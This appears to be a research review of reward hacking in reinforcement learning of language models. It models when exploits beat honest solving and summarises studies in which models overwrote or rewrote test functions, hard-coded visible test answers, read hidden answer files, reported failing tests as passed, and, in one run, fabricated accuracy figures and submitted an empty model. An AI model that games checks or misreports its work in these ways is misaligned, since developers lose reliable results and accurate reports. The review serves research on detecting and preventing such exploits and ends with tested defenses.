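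On the harder puzzles, they first trained the model with a reward only for valid answers, and its success rate rose from 0.66 to 0.77. They then set the ratio to the level where the untrained model had a *pr*/*b* of 0.92. Three runs ended with 78% to 82% honest verdicts, compared with 20% to 47% without the earlier training.

Their rule is to cut the ratio once an honest attempt has a higher expected reward than a bluff, based on the model's current success rate rather than its starting one. But a higher ratio can make models reluctant to accept correct programs. At a ratio of 3, the two code models called only about half of the correct programs correct, down from 80% and 74% before training.

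### When the model settles before it finds the honest route

An honest strategy that never passes at first has no skill to build on. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) studied this using text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, small grid puzzles introduced in 2017 to test safety problems. The agent sees the grid and its possible moves, but not the goal. Each puzzle has an observed reward, which training uses, and a hidden score for the behavior the designers wanted.

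In one puzzle, Boat Race, the agent is supposed to drive laps around a track, and it earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. Çağatan and Zhao used GRPO to train Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and the models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. For the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, the observed reward settled at about 22 while the hidden score stayed near 0. Çağatan and Zhao say the models never sampled the strategy of completing laps.

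They describe laps as the better strategy and estimate the maximum observed reward at about 50. But a much larger Qwen model, which completed laps without any training on the puzzle, earned an observed reward of only 24. Going back and forth therefore seems to earn almost as much reward as driving laps. With rewards this close, the outcome could easily depend on which strategy the model happened to sample first.

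Another puzzle, Island Navigation, has no loophole, because the observed reward is the intended score. The model loses a point for every step, and the episode ends when it reaches the goal or falls into the water. The smaller models learned to walk into the water, which lost fewer points than wandering without finding the goal. One run of the 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach the goal and scored close to the maximum of about 45, but other runs did not. A run could learn something better than ending the episode early only if it found the goal often enough.

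Çağatan and Zhao tried several ways to make the models explore more:

- A training method that compares individual steps, not just whole episodes, ended with the same strategies.
- A prompt that told the model to consider unexplored areas delayed the exploit but didn't prevent it.
- Showing the model its last 10 steps instead of its last 2 didn't help.
- A reward for more varied output had no useful effect at a low setting and made the output incoherent at a high one.

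These results fit the race model, since none of these changes helps much if the agent still reinforces a worse strategy before finding a better one. However, the agents didn't know the intended goal, so it is debatable whether going back and forth in Boat Race was an exploit or a reasonable guess about an unexplained game. When Çağatan and Zhao told an untrained model with 235 billion parameters to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22. That test involved no training, so it doesn't show whether stating the goal would prevent the lock-in. In their training runs, they used groups of only four rollouts, so a group was unlikely to contain a rare better strategy.

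### Exploits that fail at first and return

Models can also get better at the exploit with practice. *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) used GRPO to train Phi-4-mini, which has about 4 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-3B on medium and hard LeetCode problems. The rewards were almost the same as in the earlier LeetCode experiment, and a model could again replace run_tests(). Training went through the same three phases for both models across five random seeds.

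| Training steps | What the model did | Why it earned or failed to earn reward |
|---|---|---|
| About 0 to 10 | Often rewrote the tests | The new tests still checked answers, and the model's own code failed them |
| About 10 to 25 | Mostly tried to solve the problems | It rarely succeeded on medium and hard problems |
| From about 25 | Rewrote the tests again | The new tests only printed text, so any code passed |

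In the first phase, exploit attempts had a low *q* because passing a rewritten test still required code that agreed with it. Training reduced the share of these attempts, as expected from the basic argument. In the third phase, *q* was high. A single average *q* across all exploit attempts would hide this difference, because the early average barely reflects the rare rewrite that always works.

Wu and Tang suggest that trying to solve the problems in the second phase taught the model what a passing response looks like, which led it to the better exploit. The phases alone aren't enough evidence for this, because the model may have kept rewriting tests occasionally until it sampled a rewrite that always passed, which training then reinforced.

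They argue that the models returned to exploits because honest attempts earned too little reward, and they tested this in two ways. First, they trained the models on easy and medium problems instead of medium and hard ones. Phi-4-mini then kept solving problems honestly and never returned to exploits. Llama-3.2-3B solved fewer problems and still returned to them.

In the second test, Wu and Tang kept the problems the same but limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update, with caps of 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10. The lower the cap, the sooner each model returned to exploits. This test is more informative than the first because easier problems change many things at once, while the cap only reduces how much the honest passes count. It doesn't make any problem harder or any exploit more reliable, so at the start of training *p* and *q* are the same at every cap. The results therefore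 support the idea that the number of honest passes in an update matters, as well as the chance that an honest attempt passes.

The cap affects both sides of the race. With fewer correct rollouts in the update, the model's skill grows more slowly, and it gets less direct reinforcement to keep trying honestly. The experiment can't separate these two effects. Bottman and Oblomkov describe the three phases as a race running the other way, in which the model temporarily returns to honest work before settling on the exploit.

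### Predicting the step at which exploits take over

Deng and colleagues collected the largest body of evidence on the timing of this race. They ran 325 training runs on LeetCode problems, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters and 33 training setups, and produced more than 19 million rollouts. Most runs used the loophole from the LeetCode experiment. In the remaining 20 runs, the prompt showed a few example tests, and code that passed only those examples still earned full reward. For each run, they recorded the onset, the step at which exploits first made up half of the rollouts.

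A model that exploited more often before training sometimes took much longer to reach the onset than a model that exploited less. The race model offers one explanation. Suppose one model starts with an exploit propensity of 0.002 and solves 5% of its tasks, while another starts with 0.0009 and solves 0.05%. The first model exploits more often at first, but it learns to solve tasks much faster than it learns to exploit the checker, while the second model ends up exploiting it.

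An exploit's starting rate can also be a poor guide to how common it will become. In the runs with visible example tests, many responses at first passed the examples with code that was simply wrong and few hard-coded the answers, but hard-coding eventually dominated.

#### Simulating a run before starting it

Deng and colleagues' simulator, SimHack, works like a larger version of the two-variable model. For every training problem, it tracks the probabilities that a response is correct, an exploit, or neither. At each simulated step, it samples responses from these probabilities, assigns them GRPO-style advantages, and updates the probabilities for all problems. It learns from real runs how strongly a pass on one problem changes behavior on another.

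Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack on ten runs of the small model and predicted eight training setups for the large one. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. Estimates from five real runs of the same setup were off by 23.5%, which shows how much the timing varies by chance. For one of the eight setups, with a lower learning rate, both errors were zero. This would happen if the runs never reached the onset, because the last training step is recorded in that case. Without that setup, the average errors are about 12.9% and 26.9%, so SimHack is still more accurate.

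SimHack also identifies the problems where learning an exploit leads to the most exploits on other problems. In the top-ranked problem, which asks for the number of ways to color a grid, the model's code returned the right answers for the three example inputs and 0 for everything else. Reinforcing such a response can teach the model a habit it can use on any problem with visible examples.

#### More rollouts per problem

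In Deng and colleagues' runs, sampling 32 or 64 rollouts per problem instead of 16 could make exploitation start earlier. They attribute this to faster discovery of rare exploits. More rollouts also produce more honest passes on hard problems, so the race model doesn't predict in general whether they favor solving or exploiting. They probably favor exploiting when a single exploit works on every problem.

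The onset is counted in training steps, and a step with 64 rollouts per problem contains four times as many responses as one with 16. A 64-rollout run that reaches the onset in half as many steps has therefore sampled twice as many responses. The finding matters to a developer who plans a fixed number of steps, but it doesn't show that a model exploits sooner for the same number of sampled responses.

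#### Easy problems first

Developers often order problems from easy to hard so that the model can build up skill. Deng and colleagues compared this order with three other orders of the same problems. One was random, one began with the problems that the starting model exploited most often, and one ended with them. The easy-first order reached the onset earlier than many of the alternatives.

The basic argument predicts the opposite. Easy tasks push the model toward the exploit less strongly, so starting with them should delay the takeover. Suppose the pass rate for honest attempts is fixed at 40% on half of the tasks and zero on the other half, and training spends 1,000 units on each half. With *q* = 0.9 and a starting propensity of 0.0009, the exploit takes over after about 1,610 units if the tasks are mixed, 1,690 if the easy ones come first and 1,450 if the hard ones come first. If skill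 can grow and practice on easy tasks helps with hard ones, starting with the easy tasks should delay the takeover further.

Deng and colleagues tentatively suggest that the easy-first order concentrates the hard problems late in training, where correct solutions are too rare to compete much with exploits the model has already found. In a mixed batch, honest passes on easier problems still reinforce honest attempts. The easy phase may also do little to remove the exploit, because training reduces a rare exploit very slowly even when honest attempts pass more often.

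This makes the simple argument a weaker guide to whole runs. The argument still gives a plausible reason why hard problems are dangerous, but it treats each problem separately, so it can't predict what happens when the model works through several kinds of problem in sequence.

A generous start helped in Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments while an easy start didn't help here, probably because of what the model practices in each case. In the generous phase, the model practiced the same kind of puzzle that it faced after the cut, and the rule was to make the cut only once its success rate on those puzzles was high enough. An easy-first order moves on to hard problems on a fixed schedule, whether or not the model has become good enough at them to resist the exploit.

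Deng and colleagues then designed other orders by hand, tested them in SimHack and chose the four that looked most promising. In real training, runs with these orders reached the onset 96.6% later on average than runs with the other four orders, after almost twice as many steps. Before the onset, they also solved 4.7% more problems without exploits. The comparison group includes the easy-first order and the one that put the most exploited problems first, so the gain over a random order could be smaller. The new orders left the loophole open, and a delay helps only if the developer stops training before the onset.

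The early onset may also depend on how Deng and colleagues count exploits. They label a response as an exploit if it solves the problem correctly but also adds a run_tests() function that would accept wrong answers. On an easy problem, such a response passes at least as often as a plain correct solution. An easy-first order could therefore let exploits spread while the model still solves most problems, although nobody has tested this explanation.

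## Adding an exploit to an honest answer

Comparing *p* with *q* leaves out responses that combine an honest attempt with an exploit. In the LeetCode experiment, the model could write a serious solution and add its own run_tests(), which could make the response pass even if the solution was wrong.

Suppose the exploit matters only when the honest attempt fails, which happens with probability 1 − *p*, and then passes with its usual probability *q*. The combined answer passes at the rate

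$$p + (1-p)\,q$$

An honest answer passes at rate *p*, so adding the exploit gains (1 − *p*)*q*, which is positive whenever *p* is below 1. Difficulty changes the size of this gain, but training never favors leaving the exploit out. The table gives illustrative figures for *q* = 0.9.

| Honest pass rate *p* | Exploit alone | Combined answer | Gain from adding the exploit | Gain from adding honest work to the exploit |
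|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.995 | 0.045 | 0.095 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.9001 | 0.899 | 0.0001 |

At *p* = 0.95 the basic argument favors honest attempts, but a combined answer passes more often than either strategy alone. The gain is small, so the incentive is weak. If we replace *q* − *p* with this gain in the takeover equation for the ordinary gradient, an exploit that starts in 0.09% of responses reaches half of them after about 1,250 units of time on an unsolvable task, 3,120 at *p* = 0.6 and 25,000 at *p* = 0.95. A real run on easy tasks could well end before the exploit spreads that far.

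GRPO's normalization strengthens the incentive to add an exploit on easy tasks. The weight *W* is the same at pass rates of *p* and 1 − *p*, so it is large when nearly every rollout passes. In groups of 16 at *p* = 0.9, the expected advantage of adding the exploit is about 0.25 with normalization and 0.09 without it.

In the race model, training starts to reduce the exploit once *p* exceeds *q*. With combined answers, a rising *p* shrinks the gain from the exploit but never makes it negative, so training doesn't push the model to drop the exploit even as the model improves at the task.

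### When the exploit spoils a correct answer

An exploit can also do damage. Let *k* be the probability that it makes an otherwise correct answer fail. The combined answer then passes at the rate *p*(1 − *k*) + (1 − *p*)*q*, and the gain over an honest answer is

$$(1-p)\,q - kp$$

The gain is positive only when

$$p < \frac{q}{q+k}$$

so a crossover returns. With *q* = 0.9 it lies at *p* = 0.9 if *k* is 0.1, and at about 0.99 if *k* is 0.01.

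The size of *k* depends on both the checker and the exploit. Deng and colleagues gave full reward to code that passed either the original tests or the loophole's weaker check, so in their runs adding an exploit could not lower a correct solution's reward. In Wong and colleagues' runs, a replacement run_tests() with a wrong test case could reject correct code. A replacement that does nothing can't reject any code, so the exploit that passes most reliably also never makes a correct solution fail.

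In Countdown-Code, the two tricks differ in the same way. Rewriting test.py to return True still lets a correct expression pass. Changing the target from 94 to 35 makes the correct expression 4 × 25 − 6 fail, so *k* is 1.

The combined answer passes more often than the exploit alone only if *k* is below 1 − *q*, and in that case the crossover lies above *q*. If *k* is larger, the model does better with the exploit alone, and the crossover lies at *p* = *q*, as in the basic argument. That is the lowest possible crossover for a model that produces honest, exploit-only and combined answers, so training can favor exploits on easier tasks than the basic argument predicts.

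The extra length also carries a small penalty. At the earlier rate of 0.05 per thousand tokens, a 30-token exploit lowers reward by 0.0015, so adding it raises expected reward until *p* reaches about 0.998.

### What honest work still adds

Once a response carries the exploit, the honest attempt adds only

$$p + (1-p)\,q - q = (1-q)\,p$$

to its pass rate. Raising *p* by 10 percentage points raises the pass rate of an honest answer by 10 points, but that of a combined answer by only 1 point if *q* is 0.9. Training then rewards improvement at the task a tenth as strongly. As *q* approaches 1 this reward vanishes, and nothing in it maintains the skill the model already has.

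The LeetCode runs partly match this. In some runs of *Steering RL Training*, correct answers that also contained the exploit became less common toward the end of training, and answers with only the exploit replaced them. *Steering RL Training* describes this as the model "un-learning" to give correct answers. By the final evaluation, only about 15% of the responses that replaced the function also solved the problem. Khalifa and colleagues saw something similar in Countdown-Code, where some models stopped improving at the puzzle and then switched to exploits, while others stopped giving the correct solutions they had been producing.

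A vanishing reward explains why skill stops growing, but it doesn't explain why training would actively replace combined answers with pure exploits. One possible reason is that a failed honest attempt can break the exploit. If the solution contains a syntax error, or the response runs into the length limit (1,536 tokens in these runs), the code may not compile and the replaced function never runs. Suppose this happens in a fraction *j* of failed attempts. The combined answer then beats the exploit alone only if

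$$p > \frac{qj}{1-q+qj}$$

With *q* = 0.9 and *j* = 0.03, the threshold is about 0.21, close to the 20% of problems that the LeetCode model solved before training. On harder problems, the pure exploit would earn slightly more. Nobody has measured *j*, so this is only a possible explanation.

### Removing pure exploits but keeping the rest

Some of the LeetCode runs dropped successful pure exploits from the update but still rewarded correct answers that carried the exploit. When Wong and colleagues repeated this with ten random seeds, reward hacking still broke out in four of the runs. In an example run, most of the responses left in the update either solved the problem and replaced the function, or replaced it and failed.

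They explain that dropping a response, unlike penalizing it, doesn't teach the model that the exploit is bad. The combined strategy suggests a further reason. While exploits are rare, the baseline is about *p*. Of the responses that carry the exploit, a share *p* solve the problem and have an advantage of 1 − *p*. A share (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) fail both ways and have an advantage of −*p*. The rest are the successful exploits, which the training program drops. On average, adding the exploit therefore receives a push of

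$$p(1-p) - p(1-p)(1-q) = p(1-p)\,q$$

while an honest answer receives none. Dropping the pure exploits removes mostly failures of the honest attempt, so the exploit-carrying answers that remain look better than they are. At *p* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.9 the push is 0.144, compared with 0.72 if the training program drops nothing. The incentive is five times weaker but still favors the exploit.

A penalty instead keeps a successful pure exploit in the update. If the penalty takes away the whole reward for passing, the exploit earns the same as a wrong answer. The combined answer then has the same expected reward as an honest one, or less if there is any interference. This fits the earlier LeetCode result, in which penalties based on the original tests kept reward hacking at about 0%.

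A calculation by Moya and colleagues suggests another way combined answers help exploits spread. They separate the direct reinforcement of exploits from *leakage*, the effect of reinforcing correct answers on exploits. In a constructed example where exploits initially made up 30% of accepted responses, leakage was negative, so reinforcing correct answers held exploits back, but not enough to stop them. If the correct answers contain the exploit's code, reinforcing them should spread it instead.

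### Exploits as a last resort

A model that answers in one go has to decide whether to add the exploit before it knows whether its solution works. An agent that works in steps can run the tests, read the result and try the exploit only after its honest attempts fail. This avoids interference, because the agent never changes a solution that already passes.

Suppose the agent makes up to *n* honest attempts, each of which passes with probability *p*, before it uses the exploit. Its pass rate is

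$$1 - (1-p)^n\,(1-q)$$

and it reaches the exploit in a share (1 − *p*)ⁿ of its runs. This assumes that attempts are independent. In practice an agent that has failed once is more likely to fail again on the same task, so it would reach the exploit more often. The next table compares such an agent, with *n* = 3, to a model that adds the exploit to every answer.

| Honest pass rate per attempt | Every answer carries the exploit: passes that depend on it, as a share of responses | Exploit after three failures: runs that reach it |
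|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4.5% | 0.01% |
| 0.6 | 36% | 6.4% |
| 0.1 | 81% | 73% |
| 0.001 | 90% | 99.7% |

In both columns the strategy is the same at every difficulty, yet the exploit appears in the rates mainly on hard tasks. Someone who sees only these rates could conclude that the model prefers honest work on easy tasks and switches to exploiting once tasks are hard enough. Reading the answers would correct this for the first model, because its code contains the exploit even when the solution is right. It usually wouldn't for the second model, whose answers to easy tasks usually contain no exploit.

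How researchers count exploits matters for the same reason. Wong and colleagues classify a run as reward hacking when exploits outnumber correct responses. If every response carried the exploit and *q* were 0.9, this would happen only when *p* was below 0.47. Such a run could count as honest on their easy problem set, where the model initially solved 49%, but their separate tests on harder problems would expose it. Deng and colleagues also count correct solutions that carry the exploit as exploits, so they would classify the same run as reward hacking from the start.

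Finished models often behave like the agent in the second column. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) reports that frontier coding agents typically start with an honest attempt and look for the answer once it stalls, and that they rarely look for the answer on easy problems.

*Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) looked at what happens inside models before they turn to an exploit. The researchers had three open models write stories, none involving exploits, about everyday tasks going well or badly. They used the difference in the models' activations between the two kinds of story as a signal of how badly a task is going. When they told a model that its fix had failed the tests *N* times, the signal rose with *N* until about ten failures.

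They then gave the models programming tasks with contradictory tests, so that no honest solution could pass. In runs where Qwen3.6-27B eventually edited the tests, the signal rose over the ten preceding turns and was higher than in the honest runs from about five turns before the edit. But 73% of the honest runs also reached the level at which the others cheated. No fixed number of failures or signal level made the model switch.

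Subtracting a moderate amount of the signal cut the model's cheating on one task from 97% of runs to 39%. The model still recognized that the tests were impossible to satisfy, but in the honest runs it kept submitting fixes until it reached the limit. In terms of the formula, the intervention raised *n* and left *p* and *q* unchanged. Subtracting more of the signal ended the cheating, but the model then often reported that failing tests had passed.

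The pattern doesn't hold for every model. In GPT-OSS-20B, the signal was high in failing runs whether or not they ended in an exploit. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues also tested Gemma-4-31B on solvable programming problems with a forbidden function that returned the answer. It solved them honestly and never called the function in preliminary runs. But on business assignments where the evaluator kept rejecting its work, most of the Gemma runs that copied a competitor's file opened it after at most one rejection, although the instructions didn't make clear whether opening it was allowed. These experiments tested models after training, so they don't show whether reinforcement learning taught the models to wait.

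Training could also teach the agent to make fewer honest attempts before using the exploit. An extra honest attempt before the exploit adds *p*(1 − *q*) to the pass rate, which is 0.01 at *p* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.9. If the penalty for the extra steps is larger than that, the agent gets more reward by using the exploit sooner. On easy tasks the agent almost never falls back on the exploit, so training there neither strengthens nor removes that behavior.

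A rise in exploits with difficulty is weak evidence for a crossover, because an unchanged habit of using the exploit as a last resort would produce the same pattern. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on three puzzles, including Wordle and Tower of Hanoi, at five levels of difficulty. Each puzzle had a hidden solution and a bug that the models could exploit, and the rate of exploits rose with difficulty for most models and puzzles. The harder tasks that Thaman built gave the same result.

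The same ambiguity affects comparisons between models. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward hacking by coding agents, found that models that solved more problems generally exploited less, but could not rule out that the exploits had moved to harder tasks. If an agent's honest pass rate rises from 0.1 to 0.6 and the agent still turns to the exploit after three failed honest attempts, the share of runs with an exploit falls from 73% to 6%. Testing the agent on tasks that no honest attempt can pass would show that its strategy hasn't changed.

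## Loopholes on some tasks, and exploits that get harder too

In the calculations so far, every task had a loophole and the exploit passed equally often at every difficulty. Real sets of tasks are probably less uniform. A developer can write a careless test for one task and a sound one for the next, and some exploits take more skill when the task is harder. Either difference can change whether solving or exploiting earns more reward.

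### When only some tasks have a loophole

Suppose a fraction *ℓ* of tasks has a loophole, whatever their difficulty, and an exploit attempt on any other task always fails. An exploit attempt on a randomly chosen task then passes at the rate *ℓq*. As an illustration, take a mix in which 70% of tasks have an honest pass rate of 0.8 and 30% have one of 0.05. A quarter of the tasks have a loophole (*ℓ* = 0.25), and *q* is 0.95. Always trying to solve the task earns

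$$0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.05 = 0.575$$

and always exploiting earns 0.25 × 0.95, or about 0.24. A model that cannot tell tasks apart should therefore try to solve them all, although the exploit passes more often than honest work on every task that has a loophole.

A model that can tell some tasks apart does better by exploiting selectively.

| What the model recognizes | Best strategy | Expected reward | Share of tasks it solves |
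|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Try to solve every task | 0.575 | 57.5% |
| Which tasks are hard | Exploit on the hard tasks | 0.631 | 56% |
| Which tasks have a loophole | Exploit wherever there is a loophole | 0.669 | 43% |

On a hard task, an exploit attempt passes 24% of the time even if the model doesn't know whether there is a loophole, compared with 5% for an honest attempt. A model that recognizes loopholes gets more expected reward by exploiting them on easy tasks too, because an exploit passes 95% of the time when there is a loophole and an honest attempt passes 80% of the time. This model earns the most reward but solves the fewest tasks, so a developer who watches only the pass rate would see an improvement from 57.5% to 66.9%.

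For a model that recognizes difficulty but not loopholes, the crossover formula still works with *ℓq* in place of *q*:

$$d^* = d_0 - \frac{1}{g}\ln\frac{\ell q}{1-\ell q}$$

Reducing the share of tasks with a loophole from all of them to a quarter moves the crossover from *d*₀ − 2.9/*g*, where honest attempts pass 95% of the time, to *d*₀ + 1.2/*g*, where they pass 24% of the time. Closing most loopholes therefore removes the advantage of exploiting on tasks of middling difficulty but does little for the hardest ones. On a task with *p* = 0.01, exploiting still earns more until only about 1% of tasks have a loophole.

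#### Acting on a suspicion

A model often has only a hint that a task has a loophole. If *z* is the probability of a loophole given everything the model can see, exploiting earns more when

$$z > \frac{p}{q}$$

In the mix above, an exploit passes more often than an honest attempt if *z* exceeds 84% on an easy task or 5.3% on a hard one. Suppose a clue, such as an unusual file name, appears on 90% of the tasks with a loophole and 10% of the others. A task with the clue then has a loophole 75% of the time, which is enough to favor an exploit on a hard task. On an easy task with the clue, an exploit would pass 71% of the time and an honest attempt 80%. Without the clue, the chance of a loophole is 3.6%, so the model should try to solve even a hard task. A model that follows this rule exploits only hard tasks with the clue, even though loopholes are just as common on easy tasks.

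An agent with tools can also inspect the checker. In one of Thaman's tasks, the agent had to prepare data, train a small model and report its accuracy. A run of DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that checked submissions and worked out that it never loaded the trained model. The agent then made up plausible accuracy figures and submitted an empty model file, which passed the automated checks. Recalculating the accuracy on hidden data exposed the fabrication.

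Models can also learn within a session where the loophole is. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, three models each played 20 sessions of ten Wordle games, with full memory of the earlier games in the session and a file containing the answer hidden among other files. The models often played several games before they first read the file, but after that they almost always exploited it again. Some of this repetition could be a selection effect, because the sessions with at least one exploit come disproportionately from the models most inclined to exploit.

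The LeetCode and Countdown-Code training runs left the loophole open on every task, so the models never had to recognize which tasks had one. Those runs can't show whether training on a mix of tasks with and without the loophole would teach a model to try the exploit on every task, on none, or only where it works.

#### Adding the exploit everywhere

A model that adds an exploit to an honest answer doesn't need to recognize which tasks have loopholes. If the exploit never spoils a correct answer, adding it to every response raises the pass rate by *ℓ*(1 − *p*)*q*, which is positive as long as any task has a loophole. On the easy tasks in the mix, the gain is 0.0475. If the exploit makes a correct answer fail with probability *k*, it also lowers the pass rate on these tasks by 0.8*k*, so adding it raises the pass rate overall only if *k* is below about 6%. With loopholes on every task, the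 limit would be about 24%. Having loopholes on only some tasks therefore discourages exploits that can spoil correct answers, but not harmless ones.

### How exploits reach tasks without a loophole

The best strategies above assume that the model can behave differently on different kinds of task. But all tasks share the model's parameters, so exploits can also spread to tasks that have no loophole. Training on those tasks discourages exploits, because exploits fail there, and the strength of this effect depends on how difficult the tasks are.

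The table gives the expected GRPO advantage of a rare exploit attempt in the same mix, for groups of 16 rollouts.

| Task | With a loophole | Without a loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (*p* = 0.8) | +0.35 | −1.9 |
| Hard (*p* = 0.05) | +2.9 | −0.16 |

When a task has no loophole, training strongly discourages a failed exploit if the task is easy, because most of the other rollouts pass. If the task is hard, nearly all rollouts fail, so the discouragement is weak. In 46% of these hard groups, the other 15 rollouts all fail and the exploit gets an advantage of exactly zero. On hard tasks, training reinforces an exploit that has a loophole to use about 18 times as strongly as it discourages one that doesn't.

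If a developer trains only on the hard tasks and the model can't tell which of them have a loophole, exploiting earns more reward on average than honest attempts once more than about one task in 19 has a loophole. The model would then learn to try exploits on the tasks without loopholes too, where they never pass. It would lose little reward by doing so, since honest attempts on those tasks rarely pass either. Many exploits would therefore fail, and a developer who counted only the ones that pass would miss them.

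Easy tasks without loopholes can hold back exploits on the tasks that have them, but perhaps only for a while. Suppose the tendency to exploit a task is the sum of two parameters, one shared by all tasks and one for its kind, with or without a loophole. Suppose also that both are updated at the same rate by the ordinary gradient, and that *p* is 0.575, the average, on every task. If exploits start out equally rare on both kinds, the failures on tasks without a loophole at first outweigh the passes on the others, and the exploit's share falls by about 19% even where it works. But exploits fade faster where they always fail, which leaves fewer failures to learn from. The push against exploiting then weakens, and exploits spread on the tasks where they work.

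#### From arithmetic puzzles to programming problems

Khalifa and colleagues tested whether exploits spread to tasks outside training. They gave programming exercises from HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, to three models that had been trained in Countdown-Code with a loophole available. Some of these models had learned to rewrite the test file. The models could see up to three test cases per problem, and the rest were hidden. Another language model, GPT-5-nano, read each solution and flagged it as an exploit if it copied values from the visible tests or returned fixed values designed to pass them.

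Before this training, exploits made up 3% of the solutions from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that passed the visible tests and 4% of those from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on Countdown puzzles, the shares rose to 38% and 41%. For Qwen3-8B, the share rose from 3% after fine-tuning to 17% after reinforcement learning.

Some exploits were on problems with short, simple solutions. One exercise asks for the largest number below *n* that divides *n*. The visible tests used 3 and 7, for which the answer is 1, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote a function that always returns 1. In a comment, the model wrote that it had overridden the implementation to make the test pass. On another exercise, Qwen3-8B returned the right totals for the two lists in the visible tests and 0 for any other list.

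In Countdown-Code, the main exploit was to rewrite the checker, while on HumanEval the models hard-coded answers. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general disposition to exploit the reward, rather than one particular trick. But both settings present a solution file and a test file in the same format, and both prompts tell the model that it will be rewarded only if the test passes. Transfer might be weaker to a task that looks less like the training puzzles.

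Discouraging exploits on one task can also reduce them on others. When Khalifa and colleagues cut the reward for exploits during training on Countdown puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct exploited less on the programming problems too. Its share of exploits fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on a set of LeetCode problems as they increased the cut.

### When the exploit gets harder too

The basic argument holds *q* constant while *p* falls. Suppose instead that the exploit pass rate follows its own S-shaped curve, with midpoint *d*₁ and steepness *g*₁:

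$$q(d) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(g_1(d-d_1)\big)}$$

Setting this equal to *p*(*d*) gives the point where the two curves cross:

$$d^* = \frac{g\,d_0 - g_1 d_1}{g-g_1}$$

If the exploit gets harder more slowly than the honest task (*g*₁ < *g*), training favors exploits above *d*\*, as in the basic argument. If both get harder at the same rate, the curves never cross, and training favors the same strategy at every difficulty. If the exploit gets harder faster, the crossover reverses, and training favors exploits on the easy tasks. The table gives illustrative pass rates for *d*₀ = 0 and *g* = 1. In each comparison, training favors the strategy with the higher rate.

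| How the exploit changes | *q* at *d* = −3 | *q* at *d* = 0 | *q* at *d* = 3 | Training favors exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | above *d* = −2.2 |
| Gets harder slowly (*g*₁ = 0.5, *d*₁ = 2) | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.38 | above *d* = −2 |
| Gets harder at the same rate (*g*₁ = 1, *d*₁ = −1) | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.02 | nowhere |
| Gets harder quickly (*g*₁ = 2, *d*₁ = −1) | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.0003 | below *d* = −2 |

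For comparison, the honest pass rate is 0.95 at *d* = −3, 0.5 at *d* = 0 and 0.05 at *d* = 3.

The exploit determines which row applies. A replacement run_tests() that does nothing takes the same few lines on every LeetCode problem, so *q* should barely change. Rewriting a test so that it still checks the answer, as Wu and Tang's models did early in training, works only if the model's own code agrees with the new test, which probably gets harder as the problems do. Hard-coding is somewhere in between, because the model only has to copy the visible inputs and outputs, but mistakes are more likely when the inputs are long.

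#### Fewer exploits on harder problems

Khalifa and colleagues repeated the HumanEval test on LeetCode problems, which require more complex algorithms. After the same training, all three models produced a smaller share of exploits on these harder problems.

| Model | HumanEval | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17% | 10% |

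Their explanation is that harder problems make reward hacking harder to carry out successfully. In the model's terms, *q* falls with difficulty.

The figures are the hacked share *h*, the fraction of passes that are exploits, so they combine several quantities:

$$\frac{h}{1-h} = \frac{e\,q}{(1-e)\,p}$$

The ratio of successful exploits to other passes was lower on LeetCode, by a factor of 6.3 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, 3.8 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 1.8 for Qwen3-8B. If other passes were also half as common on LeetCode, successful exploits would have fallen by twice these factors. If *e* and *q* were the same on both benchmarks, a lower *p* on LeetCode would have raised *h*.

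Either *e* or *q* must therefore have fallen, but the measure doesn't count failed exploits, so it can't show which. The models may have tried to hard-code answers just as often but failed more, as Khalifa and colleagues suggest, or they may have tried less often because LeetCode problems look less like the Countdown puzzles.

The other passes also include faulty programs. Khalifa and colleagues describe a LeetCode solution that mishandled overlapping time intervals but passed because none of the three visible tests contained an overlap. They didn't count this ordinary mistake as an exploit. If such mistakes are more common on harder problems, they lower the share of exploits even if the model's tendency to exploit stays the same. The monitor's labels were also imperfect. Its agreement with human annotators ranged from 0.60 to 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected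 by chance.

#### Making only the exploit harder

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* varied the difficulty of the exploit while keeping the task, Wordle, the same. The file with the answer was hidden in one of six ways. At the easiest level, the prompt gave the file's location. At the next, the file was in the starting folder among other files. At the hardest, it was encrypted and buried in a crowded folder tree, with the key in a different folder. Each model played 30 times at each level, and the rate of exploits fell as the file became harder to reach. Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5 read the file in every run when the prompt gave its location and never read it at the other levels.

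Wordle was equally hard throughout, so the honest pass rate can't explain the drop. For most of the levels, the exploit's payoff can't either, because a model that opened the file had the answer. At those levels, the drop came from a lower chance of finding the exploit. Making an exploit harder to find lowers *e*, while making it harder to carry out lowers *q*. Encryption lowered both to some extent.

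Thaman tested four defenses against exploits on a wider set of tasks. They randomized file names or added codes that had to carry through the intermediate results, checked each step, ran the grader outside the agent's reach with strict rules for the output, and removed files that the task didn't need. Together, they cut the average exploit rate across the 13 models from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Each defense also lowered the exploit rate on its own. The strict grader lowered it the most, to 3.8%, and randomization the least, to 5.2%.

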